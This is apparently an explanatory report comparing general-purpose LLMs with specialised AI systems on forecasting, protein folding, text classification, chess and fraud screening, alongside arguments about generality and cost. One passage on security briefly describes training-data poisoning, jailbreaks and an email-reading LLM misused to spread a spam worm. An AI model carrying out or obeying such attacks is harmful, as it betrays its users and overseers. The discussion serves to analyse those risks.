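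Qiu and colleagues argue that those studies were too small. They used 8 billion observations, 17 forecasting scenarios and four forecast lengths, and found that including an LLM did improve the results. The gains were largest when the system made forecasts in a domain it hadn't trained on. When the training data mixed many kinds of series, the system needed the whole LLM. This suggests that what LLMs learn from text can help with forecasting, but it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot can beat a dedicated forecasting model.

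Models pretrained on time series don't always beat specialised ones either. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that the models' forecasts without further training depended heavily on the domains they had learned from. Even after fine-tuning (further training on the task at hand), they did not consistently beat small dedicated models by enough to justify their size. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* describes them more favourably, as often competitive with models trained on the target data. *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) compared two LLMs, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with TimesFM and two dedicated networks, and called pretrained time-series models a promising direction.

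Prior Labs reports that its broad model TabPFN-3.5, with no extra training on time series, beat TabPFN-TS-3, a version of TabPFN-3 made for time series. But TabPFN-3.5 is also newer than TabPFN-3 and has about four times as many parameters, so its breadth may not explain the result.

The best-known AI systems for weather forecasting are specialised. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), are neural networks trained on decades of weather records. They take the recent state of the atmosphere, predict its state six hours later and repeat the step to forecast further ahead. Researchers usually compare them with computer simulations of atmospheric physics, which are also specialised. If GraphCast outperforms a simulation, that is progress in weather forecasting, but it isn't evidence about general models. A chatbot that answers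 a question about tomorrow's rain may be looking up a forecast that one of these systems produced.

So no single approach is best for time series. The studies use different data and often different kinds of system. Qiu and colleagues and the earlier sceptics disagree about whether LLMs help at all, not about how far a gap has closed.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called residues, and it folds into a shape that affects what it does. AlphaFold predicts this shape from the sequence of residues, using similar sequences from other proteins as clues. Liu and colleagues describe its predictions for single chains as comparable to experimental results in many cases. ESMFold replaces the similar sequences with a language model trained only on protein sequences.

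Liu and colleagues asked four recent chat models to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins of up to 300 residues, without tools. They scored ESMFold on the same proteins but did not run AlphaFold. Their measure, the TM-score, compares the overall shape of a prediction with the real structure and is 1 for a perfect match. A random walk, which places each residue a realistic distance from the last in a random direction, provides a low baseline.

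| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | New structures from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |
| Calpha | 0.821 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| Best chat model | 0.213 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| Random walk | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best chat model on FoldBench, and GPT-6.1 Sol was the best on the other two sets. The four models' predictions were little better than random. The file format was not the reason, since they produced usable coordinates for 707 of 720 requests. No earlier test used these proteins, but the gap with specialised models can't have narrowed much when the best chat model is at most 0.08 above a random walk.

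The three sets aren't equally hard. On the full set of 200 new structures, copying the most similar structure from the training data scored 0.844, because 184 of the proteins had a relative in that data. On the full CASP16 set, copying scored only 0.469, so CASP16 is a better test of prediction.

Calpha combines a general model with specialised ones. It is an LLM that can answer questions in text. When asked for a structure, it passes its internal representation of the protein to SimpleFold, a specialised model that produces the coordinates. It also receives information about each residue from ESM2, a protein language model. Its scores are close to ESMFold's on two of the three sets, but much of its ability comes from the specialised models inside it. Connecting ESM2 directly to SimpleFold gave results at least as good on average, so routing the information through the LLM did not improve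 the predictions.

The training gave the LLM one specialised ability but made it worse at some general work. Its accuracy on 350 general knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%.

### Text classification

Text classification means assigning texts to fixed categories, such as positive and negative reviews. It is a much easier task for LLMs because they were trained on text. The main specialised alternatives are much smaller language models, such as BERT and its variants RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Developers fine-tune these models on labelled examples, and they output a category instead of writing an answer.

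*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) found that small fine-tuned models beat ChatGPT and Claude Opus, which were given instructions but no examples, in every case it studied. The small models needed few labelled training examples, and their results began to level off at about 200. *Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) used 16 datasets and found that fine-tuned small models could beat larger ones even when the larger ones had some examples in the prompt.

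By 2026 the results were closer. Valdes Gonzalez compared three models from the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. Claude outperformed GPT-4o on all four.

| Task | Best fine-tuned model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| News articles, four topics | 94.6% | 91.4% |
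| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Claude won on film reviews, tied on short phrases and lost on the other two. It might have seen some of these public datasets during training, which the study, unlike Garnelo and Czarnecki's, did not test for. Claude also cost about $2,120 per million film reviews, compared with $33 for RoBERTa. But the small models weren't always faster. On film reviews, GPT-4o given only instructions typically answered in 0.34 seconds, while RoBERTa, running on two ordinary processors, took 0.62.

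A newer LLM has overtaken specialised models at detecting anxiety in social media posts. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) gives these scores.

| Model | How it learned the task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Instructions only | 0.846 |
| MentalBERT | Fine-tuning | 0.831 |
| BERT | Fine-tuning | 0.824 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Fine-tuning | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Instructions only | 0.806 |

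The two LLMs came first and last, so a study that included only one of them could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one it tested. MentalBERT had extra training on texts about mental health, yet it beat ordinary BERT by only 0.7 points.

In other comparisons, small fine-tuned models still beat general ones. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale*, fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 0.8 billion parameters beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every criterion when marking points of grammar. Before fine-tuning, the smaller one gave unusable output for at least three-quarters of the texts. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.6, given five examples, trailed a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model by 3.7 points on one dataset and 3.3 on another.

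A specialised model's lead over general models can depend on how closely the test resembles its training data. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that leading LLMs trailed its fine-tuned model by 15 to 20 points on the main benchmark, but by 7.4 points in a separate check on real data. GPT-5 lost points for using subcategories that weren't on the list. A developer could probably prevent some of these errors by making the LLM choose from the list. That would be a fairer test of whether it understands the documents.

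For large jobs, speed may decide which kind of model to use. *WildSEEK* (2026) sorted users' questions to chatbots by type. Prompted models gave unsatisfactory results, so it fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer model in the BERT family, which sorted 1,000 questions in 11 seconds.

A user can also combine a specialised model with a general one. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa model sorted survey responses and sent any with a confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5, an LLM that was several years old by then. The combination reached an F1 score of 97.5% at 4.4% of the cost of sending every response to GPT-3.5.

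General models have come closest to specialised ones in text classification, and have overtaken them on some tasks. It seems clear that the gap has narrowed since 2024, but we can't say by how much, because the older and newer studies mostly use different datasets and give the LLMs different amounts of help.

### Chess

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a player has rating *R* and the opponent has rating *Q*, the player's expected score per game is

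1 / (1 + 10^((*Q* − *R*)/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 0.91 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Ratings from different lists can have different starting points, so only differences between ratings on the same list are reliable.

Specialised chess programs are far better at chess than general-purpose LLMs. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 on a list that ranks chess programs. In Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues' *LLM CHESS* (2025), the strongest LLM to play against a graded chess program was OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, with a rating of about 758. That is only slightly above the average for players on chess.com, the website the researchers used to set their scale.

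Many of the LLMs had trouble with much weaker opponents. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against a program that chose its moves at random, and let them ask for a list of legal moves. Only reasoning models did better than break even. The others lost 72% of their games because they failed to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly proposing illegal moves.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer LLMs against one another at chess, with the weakest model's rating set to 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 1325, o3 had 1009, GPT-5.2 had 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 236. Gemini's lead of 316 points over o3 means it should score about 0.86 per game against it, so the best LLM had improved considerably. But GPT-5.2 was slightly weaker than o3 despite being newer, so not every new model was better at chess.

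Adding Gemini's 316-point lead to o3's earlier rating gives Gemini an estimated rating of about 1,070, still more than 2,500 points below Stockfish. The scales differ, so this estimate could be off by hundreds of points, but Stockfish would still win.

An LLM's chess rating also depends on how the tester presents the game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than o3. The two models were tested differently, and Kolasani and colleagues found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt, so the ratings don't show that LLMs have become worse at chess.

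The network design of an LLM can support strong chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* also describes a Llama model, from Meta's family of LLMs, that researchers trained on chess. They estimated its rating at 2630, which is grandmaster level. A 270-million-parameter chess network from Google DeepMind reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games without searching through future moves. Both systems are specialised, because their strength came from training on chess positions.

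LLMs can also write chess programs. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports that programs written with the help of AI coding agents reached a rating of about 2100. An LLM that used one of these programs would play much better than it could alone, so anyone comparing an LLM with a specialised model has to state what tools each had.

### Results by area

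The table compares systems on the same test, except in chess, where the two ratings come from different scales. TabPFN-3 handles only tabular data, but it is in the general column because it is broader than the models it competed with.

| Area | Best specialised result | Best general result | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tables (0 = guessing, 1 = best conventional method) | Best method for each dataset: 1 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.42 | August 2026 | Garnelo and Czarnecki |
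| Loan defaults | CatBoost: better on 1 of 14 datasets | TabPFN-3: better on 13 of 14 | May 2026 | *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* |
| Intensive-care records (MIMIC) | XGBoost: 0.819 | TabPFN-3: 0.792 | October 2026 | *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* |
| Time series | Systems without an LLM | Systems with an LLM: better overall | February 2026 | Qiu and colleagues |
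| Protein structure (CASP16) | ESMFold: 0.750 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 0.224 | November 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| News topics | RoBERTa: 94.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 91.4% | February 2026 | Valdes Gonzalez |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa: 94.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 96.5% | February 2026 | Valdes Gonzalez |
| Anxiety in social media posts | MentalBERT: 0.831 | Claude Sonnet 5: 0.846 | September 2026 | *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* |
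| Chess | Stockfish: 3652 | o3: about 758 | April 2026; December 2025 | *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*; Kolasani and colleagues |

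## Why specialised systems persist or are absorbed

General models have overtaken specialised ones at some jobs and remain far behind at others, partly because learning many tasks together can help or hurt performance on each one. Cost, speed and security can also keep a narrow system in use even when a general one is just as accurate.

### Shared learning and shared costs

A general model can use what it learns from one task to do another. Film recommendations show the benefit of pooling data. A streaming service can't learn much from one customer's ratings, so it also learns from people with similar tastes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for specialisation but accept that pooling data in this way is extremely useful.

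The developer of a general model can spread the model's cost over millions of users. A small hotel that gets 30 reviews a week couldn't justify paying engineers to build a review classifier, but it can afford 30 LLM requests a week.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) similarly concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but as computation became cheaper, methods that could use more of it performed better. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes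 and the human vocal tract.

The winning systems in Sutton's examples were narrow, each built for a single task such as playing chess or recognising speech. His examples therefore support general methods, but a developer could apply those methods by training a separate large network for every task. Sutton hopes for AI agents that can make discoveries as people do, but his examples don't show that one system should do everything.

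### Stein's paradox

El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention a statistical result that seems to favour general models more directly. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein showed that estimating three or more quantities together from noisy measurements can give a lower expected total error than estimating each one separately, even if the quantities are unrelated.

Suppose we want to know ten values and have one measurement of each. The measurement errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. The obvious method is to use each measurement as the estimate. Its expected squared error is 1 for each value and 10 in total, whatever the true values are. The James–Stein method instead multiplies every measurement by

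1 − (*k* − 2)/*S*

where *k* is the number of values and *S* is the sum of the squared measurements. If all the true values are zero, *S* is 10 on average. When *S* is exactly 10, the multiplier is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, so a measurement of 1.5 becomes an estimate of 0.3.

This works because noise tends to push the measurements further from zero than the true values are. You can't tell from one measurement how much of its distance from zero is noise, but ten together give a useful indication. If *S* is very large, noise probably accounts for little of it, and the method barely changes the measurements. The table uses a formula from *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975). The formula gives an exact result for the first row and an upper limit for the others.

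| True value of all ten quantities | Total error, separate estimates | Total error, James–Stein |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No more than 6.5 |
| 3 | 10 | No more than 9.4 |

The guarantee covers only the total error. With ten quantities, the expected error on one of them can be up to about 2.5 times as large as with separate estimates. Efron and Morris used a version of the method to predict the batting averages of 18 baseball players from their first 45 attempts of the season. It pulled each player's early average towards the group average. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a rescaled measure), and the predictions improved for 15 players. One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter who hit 40% at the start and 34.6% afterwards. The method predicted 29%, which was slightly further off than his early average.

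A bank wouldn't accept more undetected fraud in return for better algebra, even if one model for both tasks had a lower total error. Stein's result is therefore no reason for the bank to replace its specialised fraud detector.

Stein's paradox applies even to unrelated quantities, so it isn't evidence of transfer between tasks. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, repeats an example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to a set of 18 baseball batting averages. Estimating all 19 together still lowers the expected total error, although the batting averages contain no information about cars. If an LLM gets better at spotting fraud by reading about scams, that must be because the two subjects have something in common, which Stein's theorem doesn't require.

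El-Mhamdi and colleagues also describe the result too broadly when they write that for any specialised estimators there is a general one that does better. The theorem shows that we can improve on the usual estimates, not on every possible set of separate estimates. If each specialised estimator ignores the data and always guesses zero, and all the true values happen to be zero, the estimators have no error and no other method can beat them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues do acknowledge that the theorem doesn't account for how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

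### No free lunch

Supporters of specialisation can cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which concern a learning method's average results over all possible problems. In one version, every method that learns to sort things into two categories averages 50% accuracy on examples it hasn't seen.

Suppose a bank has labelled eight payments as genuine or fraudulent and wants to classify two more. The correct labels for the new payments could be any of four pairs. Whichever pair a method predicts, it gets both labels right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. If all four cases are equally likely, any method, whether a sophisticated neural network or a coin toss, averages one right out of two.

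The theorem weights every possible labelling equally, including those in which fraud follows no pattern at all. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) critically examines this assumption. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert, who proved some of the original theorems, treats the equal weighting as a tool for proving other results, not as a description of the world. Those results include some about problems that are not equally likely.

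Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply that real problems tend to produce simple data. Like Chollet, they use algorithmic information theory, in which data are simple if a short program can produce them. Almost all random data are incompressible, and at most about one in 500 random strings of bits can be produced by a program even ten bits shorter than the string. Real datasets are usually much more compressible because they have patterns.

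Neural networks also seem to be biased towards simple patterns, even in data they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, into images and trained networks designed for photographs on them. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels, though the images had no meaningful layout. GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to number sequences that simple rules could generate, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

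The result from Goldblum and colleagues is a good answer to the claim that every problem needs its own learning method. It doesn't show that one trained model can match a specialist at every task, because they trained a new network for each table. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show that this is impossible, either. If all labellings were equally likely, even a specialised fraud detector would do no better than random guessing. A specialist can do well only if its assumptions fit its task, and a general model may share those assumptions.

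Goldblum and colleagues also found that a program could automatically choose among many learning methods by testing each on data held back from training. Wolpert points out that even this testing needs an assumption about which problems are likely. Both can be right, since the simplicity that real datasets share would supply that assumption.

### LeCun's case for specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that people aren't general either. We think of Magnus Carlsen as very good at chess because we compare him with other people, but an ordinary computer can play much better. In their view, people feel general because they can't see what they are unable to do.

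Goldfeder and colleagues argue against general systems mainly because resources are limited. A developer who divides a fixed amount of energy among more tasks has less for each, and each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows without limit. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for a model's parameters or push its weights in different directions. The protein model Calpha may be an example, since learning to predict structures made it worse at general knowledge questions. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that separate AI systems should handle tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry.

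The argument about energy is strongest against a system that has to do every possible task. An LLM only has to do the finite set of tasks that people bring to it, and many of these require the same skills, such as reading. Adding a task may therefore take little away from the others, or even improve them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, so the dispute is about how often this happens, which only testing can settle.

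They also point to models that send each input to a different subset of their parameters. They see this as specialisation inside an apparently general model, and as a sign that sharing all parameters across tasks doesn't work. That may be right, but a user can still give such a model many kinds of task without rebuilding it, so it is still general-purpose. If internal specialisation solves negative transfer, it weakens the case for separate products.

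Goldfeder and colleagues say their view is compatible with *The Bitter Lesson*. They argue that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a model that predicts protein structure, but the model will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. The two views seem consistent, since Sutton's own examples were specialised in the same way.

In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to do any human task better than people, as well as useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, though they object to calling it general. A system that met their definition would be an extremely general learner, even if each skill it acquired was narrow. Their proposal therefore allows AI to become more general in its ability to learn while the finished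 systems remain specialised.

### Security and specification

El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their case partly on security. An attacker can poison a model by slipping false examples into its training data. Developers usually defend against this by removing unusual data, but in a model with many parameters, honest data are so scattered that malicious data don't stand out. General models also learn from very varied web pages, which makes false examples harder to find. Because these models accept long inputs, attackers have more room to write a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.

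Specialising a system doesn't protect it from manipulation if anyone can contribute to its data. Much of the vulnerability comes from the size of the model and the source of its data, not from how many tasks it can do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues count a system as specialised if it offers few services to outside users, even if it has trillions of parameters. By that definition, a social media company's recommendation algorithm is specialised. They also say that fake accounts have gained enormous influence over what such algorithms show to billions of people.

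El-Mhamdi and colleagues' argument about access is stronger. A specialised component needs only the data and permissions for its own job, so an attacker who takes control of it can do less harm. The bank's fraud detector needs payment records and returns a probability. Someone who tampered with it could get fraudulent payments approved, but couldn't make it email customers' details to a stranger. An attacker could misuse an LLM that reads and answers email in more ways, and they cite research in which attackers could use one to spread a spam worm.

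Specification means stating precisely what a component should do, so people can check whether it does. SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, is so narrow and well defined that researchers have studied it for decades, and much modern software relies on it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that translation, drafting emails and moderating content are much harder to specify, partly because people disagree about what a good result is.

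Fraud detection falls in between. Engineers can specify that the system must output a number from 0 to 1 within a tenth of a second. But they can't write down a complete rule for which payments are fraudulent, so they use machine learning. Narrowness makes a system easier to check, but doesn't guarantee that its predictions are right. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that a tool can fit one setting so closely that it fails in any other, as a fraud detector might if criminals changed their methods.

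### What it costs to screen payments

Suppose a payment company handles 100 million payments a day and sends each one to an LLM. If each request takes 500 tokens, including the instructions and the payment record, the company uses 50 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that costs $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year.

A small classifier costs far less to run than an LLM. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports that XGBoost scores a payment in 0.6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, scoring 100 million payments a day would take about 17 hours of processor time, which would cost about $17 even at a generous $1 an hour. The company would also pay for storing data, preparing the inputs and keeping spare capacity for busy periods, but it would need most of that with an LLM too.

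In one of the text-classification tests by Valdes Gonzalez, a million requests cost $7.03–$10.90 with small fine-tuned models and $463–$2,702 with prompted LLMs. At those rates, 100 million requests would cost about $700–$1,100 with the small models and $46,000–$270,000 with the LLMs. Classifying text isn't the same as screening payments, but our $100,000 figure falls within the LLM range.

Delay may be a bigger obstacle than cost. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European bank whose XGBoost model has 200 milliseconds to judge each card payment, including preparing the data and explaining the result. The LLMs that Valdes Gonzalez tested typically took 300 milliseconds or more. The framework for US banks sets a limit of under 10 milliseconds for payments where the card is present. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) reports that a LightGBM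 fraud detector took 1.2 milliseconds per prediction. In batches, it could process 45,000 payments a second, enough to finish the company's whole day of payments in about 37 minutes.

*Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026) compared conventional models with an LLM at detecting attacks in 5G network traffic. The conventional models took microseconds to judge each sample and were nearly always right. The LLM took about 10 seconds per sample, and when the researchers added examples to its prompt, it labelled every sample as an attack. Other LLMs and faster hardware would give different results, but an LLM would have to be far faster to compete.

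Cost alone doesn't rule out using an LLM to detect payment fraud. The European bank handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08%, or about 3,360, are fraudulent. On our assumptions, sending every payment to an LLM would cost $4,200 a day. If each missed fraud cost the bank $100, the LLM would cover its cost by catching 42 more frauds a day than the existing detector, or 1.25% of all frauds. It would also have to avoid blocking many more genuine payments and run fast enough for customers at a till.

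Developers are trying to meet these conditions. *SR-Fraud* (2026) presents an LLM agent that judges each payment in a single pass, using the customer's recent activity. The agent reflects on past decisions in a separate, slower process, so customers don't wait for it. The paper reports advantages over conventional classifiers on data from a working payment platform. LLMs may therefore take over some fraud detection, especially where criminals change their methods often.

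The number of requests also affects which option is cheaper. Suppose an LLM costs $10,000 to set up for a task and $1,000 per million requests, as in the payment example. A specialised classifier costs $200,000 to build and $10 per million requests. The classifier saves $990 per million requests, so it recovers the extra $190,000 after about 192 million requests. The payment company would reach that number in two days, while a hotel chain with 1,000 reviews a day would need more than 500 years.

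### General systems that call or build narrow ones

A company can combine the two by letting a cheap classifier handle most cases and sending only the doubtful ones to an LLM. If the payment company's detector sent 1% of payments to the LLM, the LLM bill would fall from $100,000 to $1,000 a day. *Best of Both Worlds* used a similar arrangement for survey responses. It also put 20 responses in each prompt, which cut the cost of using GPT-3.5 by 70%.

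A general system can also use a specialised one as a tool. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes an LLM workflow for fraud analysts, who often want to know why two similar payments got different risk scores. Ordinary software finds comparable past payments and calculates how much each feature, such as the amount, contributed to the fraud model's scores. The LLM then writes an explanation, and another program checks it against the evidence.

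A product can absorb a specialised model without replacing it. If a bank added its detector to its chatbot, analysts would get a broader product, but the detector would still produce the scores.

An LLM that can run code may build a model instead of calling an existing one, for example by training several versions of XGBoost on the bank's records and keeping the best. The chess programs that people wrote with AI coding agents show how useful this can be. Each was still a narrow system, but it almost certainly played much better than o3 did when o3 chose its own moves.

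In a third approach, called distillation, developers use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. A hotel chain could ask an LLM to label 10,000 old reviews, which would cost $10 at our assumed price, and then fine-tune a small classifier on the labels. The classifier would learn many of the LLM's mistakes, so this works best for tasks the LLM already does well. A bank would gain little by distilling a fraud detector from an LLM that was bad at spotting fraud. It already has better labels, because customers report payments they didn't make.

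Developers can also specialise a general model by training it further, which may produce a narrow system. *SR-Fraud* tries this with LLMs for fraud detection, and compares the cost of using a commercial model billed by the token with the cost of running an open one.

These methods could increase the number of narrow systems by making them cheaper to build. If coding agents and automatic labelling cut the cost of our specialised classifier from $200,000 to $20,000, it would pay for itself after about 10 million requests instead of 192 million. A company with 100,000 requests a day would recover the extra cost in about 100 days instead of more than five years. Many companies that now use an LLM directly might then find it worthwhile to have their own classifier.

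Cheaper LLMs would have the opposite effect. If the price of LLM requests also fell by 90%, the company would need about three years to recover the cost of the cheaper classifier, and it might decide not to build it. Whether companies build more narrow systems therefore depends partly on which falls faster, the cost of building them or the price of using a general model. For very large volumes, such as card payments, specialised models would still be cheaper to run even after a large fall in LLM prices.

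Coding agents would also make narrow systems harder to count. An LLM might train a classifier to find suspicious payments in one spreadsheet, use it once and delete it. The user would have dealt only with a general system, and no list of models or survey of companies would record the narrow one.

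## Whether shared methods make AI one category

When a chatbot trains a small classifier to find suspicious payments, people call both AI, although the chatbot can discuss almost any subject and the classifier only outputs a probability. People often defend the shared name on the grounds that developers build both in much the same way. The methods overlap a great deal, but it is less clear that this overlap makes a useful category.

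### What the systems have in common

LLMs, AlphaFold, GraphCast and many systems that recommend films are neural networks, and developers train nearly all neural networks by gradient descent. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a single weight, which starts at 3. The input is 2 and the right answer is 10. The model predicts 6, so its squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to the weight is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16, so a higher weight would reduce the error. Gradient descent raises the weight by a small step. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to 3.8, the prediction becomes 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76.

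A real network may have billions of weights in many layers. Backpropagation finds the slope for every weight by starting from the error in the output and working back through the layers. The calculation is the same whether the input is a payment, an air temperature or part of a word, so engineers can use the same software and often the same chips for all three. Someone who has trained one kind of network can also learn to train another fairly quickly.

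Many of these systems also use the transformer, a network design in which each element of a sequence, such as a word, a patch of a picture or a protein residue, takes in information from the others and gives more weight to the relevant ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) lists similar transformer-based methods for text, images, speech, tables, proteins and organic molecules. But not every leading system is a transformer. GraphCast uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points on a mesh covering the globe.

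Bommasani and colleagues call this convergence "homogenization" and describe three stages. From the 1990s, developers could use one learning algorithm for many applications, but experts still had to write code to pick out useful features from pictures or sentences. From about 2010, they could use one network architecture for many applications and let training find the features. From the end of 2018, they could start from a single trained model. By 2021, almost all the leading language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT.

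Two AI systems can share a training method, an architecture or a trained model. Products built on the same LLM share all three, while AlphaFold and a chatbot share a training method and some parts of their architecture.

Research has also become more concentrated on these methods. *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), summarises an analysis of about 100,000 AI papers. The variety of topics grew from the late 2000s, then stagnated and began to decline from the mid-2010s as work concentrated on deep learning. But the analysis covered published papers, and a bank can keep using an older method long after researchers have lost interest in it.

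### How pretraining spread from pictures to proteins

Pretraining is one technique that moved between fields, and *Computer Audition* (2024) traces it from images to text and then to sound. Developers in computer vision trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned them for other visual tasks. The networks had already learned to recognise edges, textures and shapes, so they needed fewer examples of the new task. But people had to label the photographs, which limited how much data developers could afford.

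BERT's developers avoided this labeling work by hiding words in ordinary text and training the network to predict them. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, the network is given "I like ___ sprouts" and must predict the missing word. The original text provides the answer, so nobody has to label anything until the fine-tuning stage.

Researchers adapted the idea to sound in wav2vec 2.0, which learns by identifying missing content in speech recordings. Protein researchers similarly train networks to predict hidden residues from the rest of a protein's sequence. A network trained this way can learn which residues tend to occur together. Residues that touch in the folded protein often change together as the protein evolves, so these patterns contain clues about its shape. The structure predictor ESMFold uses a language model trained this way.

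Progress on LLMs can therefore help narrow systems, but ESMFold used BERT's training technique rather than the trained model. Its language model was trained on protein sequences and gained nothing directly from BERT's training on English text. Pretraining was also common in computer vision before BERT, so language researchers were borrowing from work on narrower systems too.

*Computer Audition* treats the reuse of pretrained networks as part of a wider tendency to rely on common architectures. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) warns that this tendency can oversimplify the field and lock it into one approach. A standard approach makes techniques easier to share, but researchers may neglect problems that need a different one.

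### Which failures carry over

Systems that learn from data often do badly on data unlike what they learned from. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an example from a US emergency call centre. The centre had introduced a service that translates text messages to 911 and advertised it for 55 languages. In September 2025, two of the researchers visited with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali.

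Both colleagues had trouble using the service in their own languages. It was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, although most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. One colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The person texting wouldn't know a machine was translating, and the dispatcher usually couldn't read the original message to check the translation.

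Court and colleagues could not find out exactly what kind of model the service used, but they could still expect these problems because trained translation models of different designs tend to do worse on unfamiliar forms of a language. This was a useful inference from a broad category to a particular product. Their test was too small to measure how often the service fails, but they identified two groups of people for whom it might.

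But sharing a method doesn't make two systems fail on the same cases. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) studies whether systems with a common origin all give bad results to the same people. Suppose five employers use software to screen job applicants, and each program rejects 10% of good candidates. If the errors are independent, a good candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If all five programs use the same model on the same information, the chance is 1 in 10.

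The paper found that sharing training data seemed to make outcomes more alike, and also tested the effect of sharing foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a foundation model's flaws can pass to every model adapted from it. A fraud detector and GraphCast share neither training data nor a foundation model. Both may do badly on unfamiliar data, but the fraud detector's mistakes about payments don't help us predict errors in GraphCast's weather forecasts.

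### Objections to treating AI as one thing

Kerry and Mishra accept that neural networks in different fields share backpropagation and gradient descent, but deny that LLMs therefore drive progress in vision, robotics or health care. They point out that most systems for autonomous driving and medical imaging use specialised models. They also argue that a model for spatial reasoning or protein folding poses different risks from one that writes text, and needs different tests.

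Kerry and Mishra worry that governments which equate AI with LLMs will neglect other work. A national plan might fund more LLM training and leave too little money for robotics or weather prediction. This is a strong objection to using LLMs to represent all of AI. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the systems have enough in common to share a name, because that claim rests on shared methods, and Kerry and Mishra accept that the methods are shared.

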